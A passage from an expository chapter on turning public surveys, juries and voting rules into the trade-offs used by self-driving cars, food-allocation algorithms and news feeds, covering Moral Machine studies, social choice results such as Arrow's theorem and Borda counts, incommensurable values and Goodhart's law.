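The Moral Machine did not give people the option of saying that the car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of offering that option. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain who roughly matched the two populations in age, sex and ethnicity. About half had to say, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

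Among people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who were also offered equal treatment as a third option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common choice on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. One could just as accurately describe the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which the car would decide "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%) and social status (84.7%). But on half the questions, support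 for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users of their site, who adjusted sliders after playing to show how much each feature should count. The midpoint meant that a feature should not count at all. It was the most common answer for sex and fitness, and also for status, even though users had favoured high-status characters in the game. For age, most answers still favoured the young. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices.

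The two teams' results agree more than their dispute suggests. When people are given the option, they most often answer that a car should ignore sex, fitness and status, and both teams found support for saving more lives. They mainly disagree about age, which matters because the German rules forbid any distinction by age. A government that relied on the game would conclude that the public opposes that rule, whereas Bigman and Gray's results would lead it to the opposite conclusion.

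Even "equally" is ambiguous, as Paulo and Bigman point out in a later paper that proposes impartiality instead. A car could treat people equally by ignoring their ages and saving as many as possible, by choosing at random, or by exposing everyone to the same risk. In the cyclist example, equal risk means position D, which is more dangerous for all three people than position B, so few of the 97.9% can have meant that.

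### Ordinary driving and other questions

Surveys about everyday traffic collect information closer to what engineers need. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of traffic and asked how a self-driving car should drive. Respondents cared about more than avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves to protect other road users. Respondents in an earlier US study were less generous. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. People may find a slightly higher risk easier to accept than certain death, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

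In *Morality on the road* (2025), Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues described minor traffic incidents to professional philosophers. The philosophers' judgments depended on the driver's character and on whether the driver followed the rules, as well as on the outcome. The Moral Machine covered pedestrians' lawbreaking but not the driver's conduct, so it probably missed part of what people care about. But philosophers aren't a sample of the public, and only a wider survey would show how much weight other people give each factor.

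How people are asked to answer can matter as much as the scene they are shown. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described two road safety programmes. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people asked to choose preferred the first, which spends roughly $614,000 more for each of the 70 additional lives it saves. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Nearly all their answers implied that the cheaper programme was better, so an agency could get either result by choosing which question to ask. People who choose between options seem to focus on the most important feature, here lives, while people who have to supply a number give more weight to cost.

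Observed behaviour doesn't depend on how anyone words a question. In 2020 Awad and colleagues wrote that there were no real consumer choices to record. Robotaxi passengers now make such choices every day, but they accept the risk only for themselves, and the cyclists their Waymo passes have not agreed to it. Behaviour can also reflect habits that people would not defend, as when Twitter users reacted to angry tweets they did not want to see. A food charity in Pittsburgh had the same problem with its records.

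### Dividing donated food

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Its dispatchers decide where each donation goes, and on a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to change this but faced a trade-off. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, where the nearest recipient may need the food less.

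For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the charity's stakeholders design an algorithm to recommend recipients. The group included the three employees who oversaw donations, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Each stakeholder built a model of their own views in several steps.

The researchers began with factors stakeholders had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as the distance to the recipient, the poverty rate among its clients and the time since its last donation. Each participant then saw pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get a donation. Suppose a volunteer chooses a pantry 8 miles away with a poverty rate of 50% over one 2 miles away with a rate of 10%. She is accepting 6 more miles of driving to reach a pantry with a poverty rate 40 percentage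 points higher, so each point is worth more than 0.15 miles to her. If she won't send a driver 10 miles further for another 20 points, each point is worth less than 0.5 miles. Software fitted weights to each participant's choices in this way, allowing for some inconsistency.

Participants who wanted more control could also set the scores for each factor directly. If this changed their minds, they went through a new set of pairs. They then saw both models, with examples of the decisions each would make, and picked the one that represented them better.

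For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank, and the recipient with the most points goes to the top of the list. (The next section covers how such a vote works and what can go wrong with it.) The dispatcher sees each recipient's total, its average rank among each group of stakeholders and the features that make it stand out. The algorithm only recommends, so a person still makes the decision.

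Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on the charity's past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. It distributed food more equitably, sending more to recipients in greater need, without making deliveries less efficient, as measured by distance. The dispatchers' choices had therefore not been on the Pareto frontier between need and distance.

This result is encouraging, but the dispatchers were a weak standard of comparison because they had worked in a hurry. An algorithm with weights chosen by the staff alone might have done as well. The test also involved no deliveries, so it can't show whether volunteers would accept the trips. The better evidence for participation is that people were confident their models represented them and thought the resulting algorithm was fair. But these volunteers had helped to build it, and only 15 of the original 23 completed every session.

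### A citizens' jury

Lee and colleagues' participants mostly built their models alone. A *citizens' jury* instead brings together a small group, chosen to resemble the population, to hear from expert witnesses, discuss the evidence and vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day British juries of 18 people each. The jurors considered the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which lenders also face because the most accurate model may be the hardest to explain to the people it affects.

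The jurors compared three systems, ranging from easy to explain to highly accurate, in recruitment, criminal justice and two medical settings. They favoured accuracy for medical decisions. In the other settings they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy, partly because it could help people improve their prospects. The same reasoning applies to someone refused a loan, though the jurors did not consider credit.

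Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drew on the juries in its 2020 guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. The guidance isn't binding, so the jurors influenced official advice but didn't decide what companies must do. No jury of this kind is known to have set a weight in a working fleet, news feed or credit model.

### Objections and replies

If people make up their preferences when asked, a larger survey only gives a more precise average of made-up answers. Awad and colleagues accept that their method and Bigman and Gray's may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". The usual response is to let people reconsider their answers, as Lee and colleagues did by having participants go back and forth between comparing pairs and assigning scores. This makes a person's answers more consistent, but Lee and colleagues found that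 the way a person builds a model may influence the resulting views.

Views may also change after the exercise ends. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, argues that projects like *WeBuildAI* are good for setting initial rules but give people no way to switch between sets of rules later. He proposes, but has not tested, a system in which communities maintain machine-readable profiles of their values and users choose which profile applies. This suits news feeds better than self-driving cars, because a passenger and a cyclist can't each choose their own profile for the same manoeuvre, so somebody would still need a rule for resolving the conflict.

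Researchers can partly correct for framing effects by asking the same question in several ways and relying only on the answers that stay the same. People prefer to save more lives however the question is framed, but their preference for saving the young depends on the framing. A survey therefore can't settle whether to favor the young, although it can show a government that the issue is open.

Many people also don't know what would follow from the option they choose. In *Position*, a paper on the values of AI systems in general, Kazeev and Phan (2026) note that people in rich countries tend to overestimate extreme poverty and underestimate how many children are vaccinated. Someone similarly mistaken about how often robotaxis crash might reject a trade-off they would otherwise accept. Researchers can ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and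 Phan consider this an improvement but not a complete solution.

A jury can instead correct the belief, and deliberation seems to change minds. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Compared with a control group, participants from the two parties moved closer together on policy. But organizers choose the witnesses and write the briefing papers, so they can influence a panel just as question wording influences a survey.

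Some preferences are clear and stable but prejudiced. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but nobody should conclude that the public wants racist cars. One solution is to withhold information such as race from participants. Lee and colleagues didn't show participants the recipients' addresses or types of organization, because these might have hinted at the clients' race, sex or age.

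Another solution is to collect every preference and discard those that violate a rule chosen in advance. Kazeev and Phan argue that AI systems should respect a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness whatever people prefer, while many other trade-offs remain open. Under a standard like this, a majority could decide how many defaults a bank should accept, but not that it should refuse loans to a minority. Applying the rule is difficult when people disagree about what counts as prejudice. Some people consider sparing a child before an adult unlawful discrimination and others consider it common decency, so filtering out that preference means siding with the first group.

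None of these remedies helps people who never took part. The clients who eat the food had no role in designing 412 Food Rescue's algorithm. According to the researchers, clients generally don't know where the food comes from, and the charity had no contact details for them for privacy reasons, so staff at the recipient organizations represented them. Nearly all the participants were white, because the researchers had recruited whoever answered an email. Next time, they planned to recruit minority participants directly and look for ways to include clients. Random selection with reserved places would also help, since it doesn't depend on who reads the charity's emails. Until then, clients depend on pantry staff who know them well but have interests of their own, such as avoiding deliveries just before closing time.

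## Combining many people's judgments into one rule

A survey produces many answers, but an objective function needs a single exchange rate between each pair of values. *Social choice theory*, a field that spans economics, philosophy and computer science, studies how to combine many people's answers into one.

Suppose five voters state how many hours of extra travel they would accept to avert one death: 200,000, 400,000, 600,000, 800,000 and 1,000,000. The average and the *median*, or middle answer, are both 600,000. If the planners use the average, the fifth voter can raise the result to 1,000,000 by reporting 3,000,000. The first voter has much less power to lower it, because nobody can report less than zero.

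If the planners use the median, exaggerating achieves nothing. The fifth voter is already above the median, so a higher answer leaves the median at 600,000, and an answer below 600,000 would lower it. The fourth and fifth voters can't raise it together either. The median also beats any other number in a majority vote. For example, the first three voters prefer it to 700,000.

These advantages depend on *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each voter has an ideal answer and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. That is plausible for most exchange rates, but some people dislike compromises. A driver might think that a slightly lower speed limit wastes time without saving many lives, and prefer either a much lower limit or none.

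The median is hard to manipulate because it does not depend on how far away the other answers are, but this can also make it harsh on a large minority. If 51 voters answer 200,000 and 49 answer 1,000,000, the median is 200,000, and it would still be 200,000 if the 49 answered 10,000,000.

### Medians that contradict each other

With more than two values, the medians may be inconsistent with one another. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, 2015) gives an example in which three voters compare the harm from clearing forest, using gasoline and making trash.

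| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing an acre | Bags of trash as bad as a gallon | Bags of trash as bad as clearing an acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent. Voter 1, for example, thinks an acre is as bad as 100 gallons and a gallon is as bad as 2 bags, so an acre is as bad as 200 bags. But the medians are inconsistent. They make an acre as bad as 200 gallons and a gallon as bad as 2 bags, which implies that an acre is as bad as 400 bags, but the median for the direct comparison is 300.

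An agency that followed these medians could end up back at the option it started with. Faced with 350 bags of trash, it would rather clear an acre of forest, which is only as bad as 300 bags. It would be indifferent between clearing the acre and using 200 gallons of gasoline. But 200 gallons are as bad as 400 bags, so it would rather have the 350 bags. A weighted sum can't represent all three medians, because in a weighted sum any two of the exchange rates between forest, gasoline and trash determine the third.

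### The closest consistent rates

*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) proposes choosing the consistent set of exchange rates closest to the votes. The simplest way to measure closeness is to add up the gaps between a proposed set and everyone's answers. By this measure, the best set is 200 for forest and gasoline, 1.5 for gasoline and trash, and 300 for forest and trash. The gaps for these three rates add up to 200, 2.5 and 400 respectively, for a total of 602.5. The rule changes the smallest of the three medians because changing a small number adds little to the total.

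The result therefore depends on the units. If the voters measure forest in ten-thousandths of an acre, their answers about forest shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the rates for gasoline and trash become the large numbers. The rule now chooses 2 bags per gallon instead of 1.5, although nobody has changed their mind about anything. (The weights in the speed-limit example had a similar problem when the planners rescaled hours and deaths.)

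Conitzer and colleagues solve this by measuring distance with logarithms:

distance between x and y = |log x − log y|

This distance depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 400. Changing the units multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same. Conitzer and colleagues prove that this is the only distance-based rule that meets a strict version of the units test and always picks the median when there are two activities. Logarithms also turn the requirement that two rates multiply to give the third into addition, which makes the answer easier to compute. *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) presents a faster method for cases with thousands of activities.

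On the forest example, however, the logarithmic rule doesn't produce a single answer. The medians disagree by a factor of 400/300, or 4/3, and the rule can correct any of the three rates by that factor. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so one can check this by comparing a rate with each vote, dividing the larger number by the smaller, and multiplying the results. For 150 gallons per acre, the ratios to the three votes are 1.5, 2 and 4/3, which multiply to 4.

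| Gallons per acre, bags per gallon, bags per acre | Products of the ratios | Total product |
|---|---|---|
| 150, 2, 300 | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
| 200, 1.5, 300 | 3 × 4 × 3 | 36 |
| 200, 2, 400 | 3 × 3 × 4 | 36 |

All three sets are equally close to the votes, and so are sets that split the correction, such as 180, 2 and 360. An acre could count for 300 bags or 400, and somebody would have to break the tie. With thousands of voters, many answers would usually fall close to each median, so the range of tied results would be much narrower.

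Requiring consistent trade-offs can also override a majority. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two of three voters think a gallon of gasoline is twice as bad as a bag of trash, and the third thinks it is half as bad. Their solution matches the third voter's view, because the other two disagree sharply about deforestation and the trade-off rates among gasoline, trash and deforestation must be consistent. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether voters could gain by misreporting their views, so the repaired rule may be easier to manipulate than the median.

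### Arrow's theorem

People often find it easier to rank options than to state an exchange rate, but rankings have a problem of their own. Suppose three voters rank the speed limits as follows:

- Voter 1: high, middle, low
- Voter 2: middle, low, high
- Voter 3: low, high, middle

Two of the three prefer a high limit to a middle one, two prefer the middle limit to a low one, and two prefer the low limit to the high one. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so whichever limit the planners choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

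The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't confined to majority voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he placed on any method of turning individual rankings into a collective one:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
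- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method satisfies all five conditions, so a society has to decide which one to give up. Using the median means giving up unrestricted domain, because the median is reliable only if preferences are single-peaked. Voter 3's preferences are not single-peaked, because Voter 3 likes both extremes better than the middle.

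The algorithm at 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity, violates the last condition instead. It awards points by rank, a method called the *Borda count*. Suppose three stakeholders' models rank pantry A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the food goes to B. If C closes for the day, A wins by three votes to two, so whether A or B gets the food depends on the presence of a pantry that nobody ranks first.

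A Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If A's three supporters had moved B to the bottom of their lists, A would have won with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. Manipulating the result this way is harder at the charity, where people train a model in advance and don't know which pantries it will have to rank.

### Scores instead of rankings

Arrow's method uses only rankings, which don't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Numerical scores relax the independence condition by letting the collective choice between two options depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other, as well as on which one they prefer.

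But scores help only if a point means the same for everyone, as it had to for the two districts in the robotaxi example. Suppose two residents score the high limit 1 point above the low one, and a third scores the low limit 5 points above the high one. The low limit has the higher total. But the third resident may simply use bigger numbers than the others. If dividing her scores by ten puts them on the same scale as the others, the high limit wins. Her ranking is the same on either scale, and we can't tell from the scores which scale is right.

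Adding up welfare requires comparing the size of people's gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing how well off they are. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that welfare scores lead back to Arrow's impossibility if they can't be compared between people in any way. An exchange rate avoids part of this difficulty, because 600,000 hours per death means the same thing whoever says it. Planners can take the median of people's rates without knowing how strongly anyone feels.

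### A model for every voter

A self-driving car can't poll a million people in an emergency, so Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that models of people's preferences could vote in their place. They built a system in four steps, using 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 players of Moral Machine, an online game about unavoidable crashes.

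The first step was to collect the answers, and the second was to fit 23 weights to each player's choices. Twenty of the weights were for the game's 20 characters, and the other three were for the size of the group, whether it was in the car, and whether it was crossing legally. A player's model scores each possible outcome as the weighted sum of its features. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the probability the model assigns to the player choosing the higher-scoring outcome.

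The third step averaged everyone's weights into one model, and the fourth used that model to choose between the outcomes a car could still bring about. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with the averaged model, the outcome with the highest average score wins under the Borda count, simple plurality voting and other common rules. This seems to spare designers a difficult choice between voting rules, but the rules agree only because the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements.

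Like adding up scores, the averaging compares people with each other, though less visibly. A player whose answers follow a clear pattern gets larger weights than one who wavers, because the model can predict the consistent player's answers with more certainty. That player therefore has more influence on the average, whether or not she cares more about the outcome.

To test the averaging step, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices in 3,000 dilemmas with a Borda count based on a sample of the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten, so averaging gave nearly the same choices as a fuller vote. The figures don't measure whether either choice was morally right or how well the models represented the players.

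There is reason to doubt that the models captured each player's judgments accurately, because players answered about 14 questions each, fewer than the number of weights in each model. In a simpler simulation with 10 weights, models trained on 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models trained on 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over many voters, but mistakes that many players share wouldn't cancel out. Later work predicted players' choices better by assuming that people's weights have something in common.

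They also admit that the choice of features is contentious. The features include sex and profession but not the probability or severity of injuries. They would use the vote only if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not dictate what to do.

### When averaging shrinks a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a further problem with the averaging step, using a population of two groups with full agreement within each.

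Imagine a news feed on which 70% of users care only about how local a story is and 30% care only about how well sourced it is. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for local interest and 0.3 for sourcing. The groups disagree whenever one story is more local and the other is better sourced. The minority's preferred story ranks higher only if its lead in sourcing is more than 7/3 times its deficit in local interest. If the differences between stories are spread evenly, that happens in 26% of disputes, which is less than the minority's 30% share of users.

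The general formula represents each group's weights as an arrow. The angle between two groups' arrows measures their disagreement, from 0° for complete agreement to 180° for complete opposition.

minority's share of disputes won = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
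|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | None |

The minority thus loses influence as its disagreement with the majority grows, which is when it needs influence most.

The minority does even worse if people report their weights strategically. In the news feed example, the majority could pretend to dislike good sourcing by reporting weights of 0.90 for local interest and −0.43 for sourcing. The average weight on sourcing would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero, so the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority always gets its way when the two groups' reports are stable, meaning that neither group could do better by changing its own report. If the groups are nearly equal in size and strongly opposed, there may be no stable pair of reports.

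The result for honest voters is more worrying than the strategic result because it doesn't depend on anyone misreporting their views. The strategic result assumes that people know what others will report and can set their weights directly. Moral Machine players could not do that, but a small panel of stakeholders might be able to.

Real populations also contain many overlapping groups, so the percentages are only illustrative. In a majority vote between the same two groups, the minority would lose every dispute, so averaging gives it more influence than majority rule does, though still less than its share. A 98.2% match with a vote among individual models therefore offers minorities little reassurance, because they may be losing under both methods.

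### Ways to protect a minority

Using the median of each weight instead of the average would stop any one person from gaining by lying. But in the news feed example, the median weights are 1 for local interest and 0 for sourcing, so the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest.

Another method, *random dictatorship*, draws one voter at random and uses that person's weights. The minority has a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody has a reason to lie, because anyone's answers might be the ones used. Feffer and colleagues report the usual objections, that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. These objections are strongest for a decision made once, such as a national rule for crashes. If a food charity drew a new voter for each donation, the luck would even out over a year, though an eccentric voter could still send a donation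 to the wrong place.

A charity could get a similar result without the lottery by keeping track of whose preferences have won so far. If 70% of stakeholders always want to send food to the nearest pantry and 30% to the neediest, the neediest could get about three donations in every ten. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules with this aim on Moral Machine data, using models of whole countries as the voters. It cautions that the results don't show such models are fit for real use. Taking turns makes sense for food deliveries but less so for cars passing cyclists, who need to know what the next car will do.

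A minority may care more about preventing the worst outcomes than about winning its share of disputes. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, therefore study rules that decide which options are acceptable and leave the final choice for later. Under one of them, a group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all of them prefer a large enough share of the other options. The larger the group, the smaller that share has to be:

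required share of better options > 1 − (group's share of voters)

Suppose 50 passengers, 30 cyclists and 20 oncoming drivers vote on the four positions for passing a cyclist, and each considers only their own risk. Cyclists are 30% of the voters, so they can block a position if more than 70% of the positions are better for them. They can block A, because the other three positions, or 75%, are all better for them. Passengers can likewise block D, their worst position. That leaves B, which is safest for the cyclist, and C, which has the lowest total risk. Passengers and drivers could also block B if more than 50 of them found it unacceptable.

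This protects the cyclists from the worst position but doesn't give them the one they want. If they were only 20% of the voters, they could not block A. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that makes an option harder to block the more people approve of it. They tested several rules on five data sets from elections, evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas, and found that rules that lacked a given protection in theory also failed to provide it in practice. A possible weakness is that voters could keep their full blocking power by calling every option unacceptable, although the size of their group would still limit how much they could block.

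Bridging algorithms, which X uses to choose Community Notes, require support from opposing camps. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting rule alone can reconcile deeply conflicting values, and also recommend discussion between the groups.

### What a voting rule takes for granted

All these methods require somebody to decide first who votes and on what. Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate view, because the result depends on whose views designers include and how they measure and combine them. Even a simple count of Moral Machine players involves such a choice. Countries with many young internet users dominate if each player gets one vote, while giving each country one vote gives a player in a small country far more influence than one in a large country.

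The organizers also have power because they draw up the options. If a company replaces position A in the cyclist example with three nearly identical versions, the list grows to six. The cyclists can now block only the worst of the three dangerous versions, because just four of the six positions are better for them than the next worst, and four sixths is less than 70%.

Splitting a question into parts can also change the answer. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three voters who agree that a gallon of gasoline contributes one unit to global warming and one to energy dependence, but disagree about how many bags of trash it takes to match the harm of each unit.

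| | Warming | Energy dependence | The whole gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the organizers ask about the gallon as a whole, it comes out as bad as 3 bags. If they ask about its effects separately and add the medians, it comes out as bad as 2. Neither way of asking is obviously wrong, so organizers who knew roughly what people thought could choose whichever gave the answer they wanted.

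A voting rule also can't determine which questions should never go to a vote. If most voters gave no weight to the harm that refused loans do to a minority, the median weight would be zero, even with the method working as designed. Preventing this requires a constraint set in advance, like the minimum standard that Kazeev and Phan propose. Existing law is such a constraint for Noothigattu and colleagues' car, which in Germany would have to ignore the weights for age and sex even if all 1.3 million voters wanted it to use them.

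## Why the agreement is hard to write as a formula

Even after a society has surveyed its members and found an acceptable way around Arrow's theorem, the numbers it puts into an objective function may not match what people agreed on. There may be no correct rate for trading some options off against others, and people may use the same word for different things. A formula that fits today's cases may also fail when people adapt to it or when something unexpected happens.

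### Values without a common measure

Two options can be easy to compare even if the values behind them differ in kind. Safety and speed are very different values, yet nobody hesitates between a child's life and a one-second delay. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that this is possible because incommensurability is a relation between options. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality can't be ranked on a single scale. His view doesn't justify the conclusion *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws from it, that no weights for human values are correct.

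Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that such pairs exist. For example, someone who knows all the risks might compare two of the positions for passing a cyclist, B, which is safest for the cyclist, and C, which has the lowest total risk.

1. She judges that neither B nor C is better.
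2. C+ is the same as C, except that the oncoming driver's risk is 0.4 instead of 0.5. C+ is therefore better than C.
3. If B and C were equally good, C+ would also be better than B.
4. She judges that C+ is not better than B.
5. So, if her judgments are right, B and C are not equally good, and neither is better.

Ordinary ties behave differently. If two routes both take 45 minutes and nothing else matters, saving one second on either route settles the choice.

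The argument relies on her judgments in steps 1 and 4, which may be wrong. Perhaps one position is better and nobody can tell which, though Wang describes this as a minority view among philosophers. Or the word "better" may be vague, as "heap" is.

Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. A version of B that exposed the passenger and the oncoming driver to a risk of 30 each would clearly be worse than C. Those two risks could then be lowered a little at a time until they reached 3, as in B. Chang argues that no such small step could make a comparable pair of options incomparable, so B and C must be comparable. She calls the relation between them *parity*. Critics reply that similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes.

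*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) challenges the idea that some options are incomparable. In a simplified version of its argument, a quiet street and a quick commute are incomparable for two neighbours, Ann and Ben, and the city tosses a coin to decide who gets which.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann gets quiet, Ben gets speed | Ann gets speed, Ben gets quiet |
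| Plan 2 | Both get quiet, and Ben's street is slightly quieter | Both get speed |

Under either plan, each neighbour has an even chance of quiet or speed. Plan 2 also gives Ben a chance of something slightly better, so it seems to be the better plan. Yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of plan 1, because every comparison requires weighing somebody's quiet against somebody's speed. It seems absurd for one gamble to be better than another if none of its outcomes is better. This is a reason to doubt that quiet and speed are incomparable, although a defender of incomparability could instead reject the principle that a better gamble must have a better outcome.

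### What acting proves about the exchange rate

Engineers can reply that the car has to pass the cyclist somehow, so it will apply some exchange rate whatever philosophers conclude, just as the planners who set the speed limit did. That much is correct, because a system can have a rate even if people refuse to name it.

But the reply doesn't show that the rate is justified. Wang notes that a person who picks one option may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. Engineers usually adjust a self-driving car's weights until the car performs reliably in test scenarios, and Wang observes that nobody claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear risk.

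Consistency is a better argument for choosing a rate. When agencies use different rates, as the road and rail agencies did, they save fewer lives than they could for the same lost time. A society therefore has a reason to pick one rate from the reasonable range and keep to it, much as drivers have a reason to keep to the same side of the road. The official value of a statistical life works partly this way. Another rate in the range would have been just as reasonable, so the chosen one gets its authority from how people chose it. Chang makes the related point that individuals can give themselves a reason to pursue one of two options on a par by committing to it.

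Wang also suggests that software could identify hard choices by holding several acceptable sets of weights and treating one option as better than another only if it scores higher under every set. Suppose the planners consider any rate from 500,000 to 2,000,000 hours per death reasonable. Moving from the high limit to the middle one loses 400,000 hours per death averted, so the middle limit is better at every rate. Moving from the middle limit to the low one loses 1,200,000 hours per death averted, so the low limit is better at some rates and worse at others. The software can reject the high limit and report that the remaining choice is hard. Reducing the hours lost under the low limit by 10,000 wouldn't change that, as expected from the small-improvement argument.

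Wang has not built such a system and accepts that a moving car often can't stop to consult anyone. But the car's designers could still run the check and bring the hard cases to the public before the car is on the road.

### Words that people define differently

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as art, democracy and social justice. People usually mean "democratic" as praise, but democracy has several elements, and people disagree about which matter most. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and each can defend its own use with good arguments. Gallie thought argument could improve the rival views, but he did not expect it to end such disputes.

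Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use this idea in *Measurement and Fairness* to separate two kinds of disagreement about algorithms. In one, people agree on what a word means but disagree about how to measure it. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system, for example, added up the wages a claimant received in each monthly period, counted from the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 a month could appear to earn £2,000 if paydays on 30 March and 29 April fell in the same period. People could see that this was wrong without rethinking what income means.

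People may also disagree about what fairness means. Critics of the invented lender could object that it refuses a much larger share of good borrowers in group B than in group A, and the lender could reply that its score is calibrated. The critics are judging fairness by who bears the errors and the lender by what a score means, and the fairness theorems show that the lender usually can't satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach call this a dispute about values and object to conducting it in mathematics, which makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

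Even people who agree that a gap matters may disagree about its size. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used shelter data from a large North American city to simulate a policy of housing families first. With enough homes for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugees would get one, compared with 4.4% of other people. An official might see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone waiting for a home might notice that refugees' chances are about a quarter higher. A similar choice arises in lending, where group B's approval rate is half of group A's but its refusal rate is three times as high.

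The best reply is that a society can say which meaning of fairness applies to a particular decision, such as approving a car loan, and choose a formula that measures it, without settling what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach would also look at the consequences of using that formula, which can rule out some candidates. A calibrated score that led the lender to refuse everyone in group B would be hard to defend under most accounts of fairness. Several candidates would remain, and people would have to choose between them for moral or political reasons.

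### Proxies under pressure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. So the fact that a proxy tracked a value before anyone pursued the proxy is weak evidence that it will still track the value afterwards. The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is a little too strong because some measures remain good after they become targets.

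Suppose a news feed has 50 informative posts and 50 uninformative ones. Thirty of the informative posts and ten of the uninformative ones get many comments, so 75% of the posts with many comments are informative. The company then promotes posts with many comments. Publishers learn that insults attract comments and add insults to the uninformative posts, 40 of which now get many comments. Only 30 of the 70 posts with many comments are informative, or 43%, which is worse than choosing posts at random. Facebook may have caused this kind of adaptation in 2018, when a Polish political party reported making more of its posts negative to suit the new ranking.

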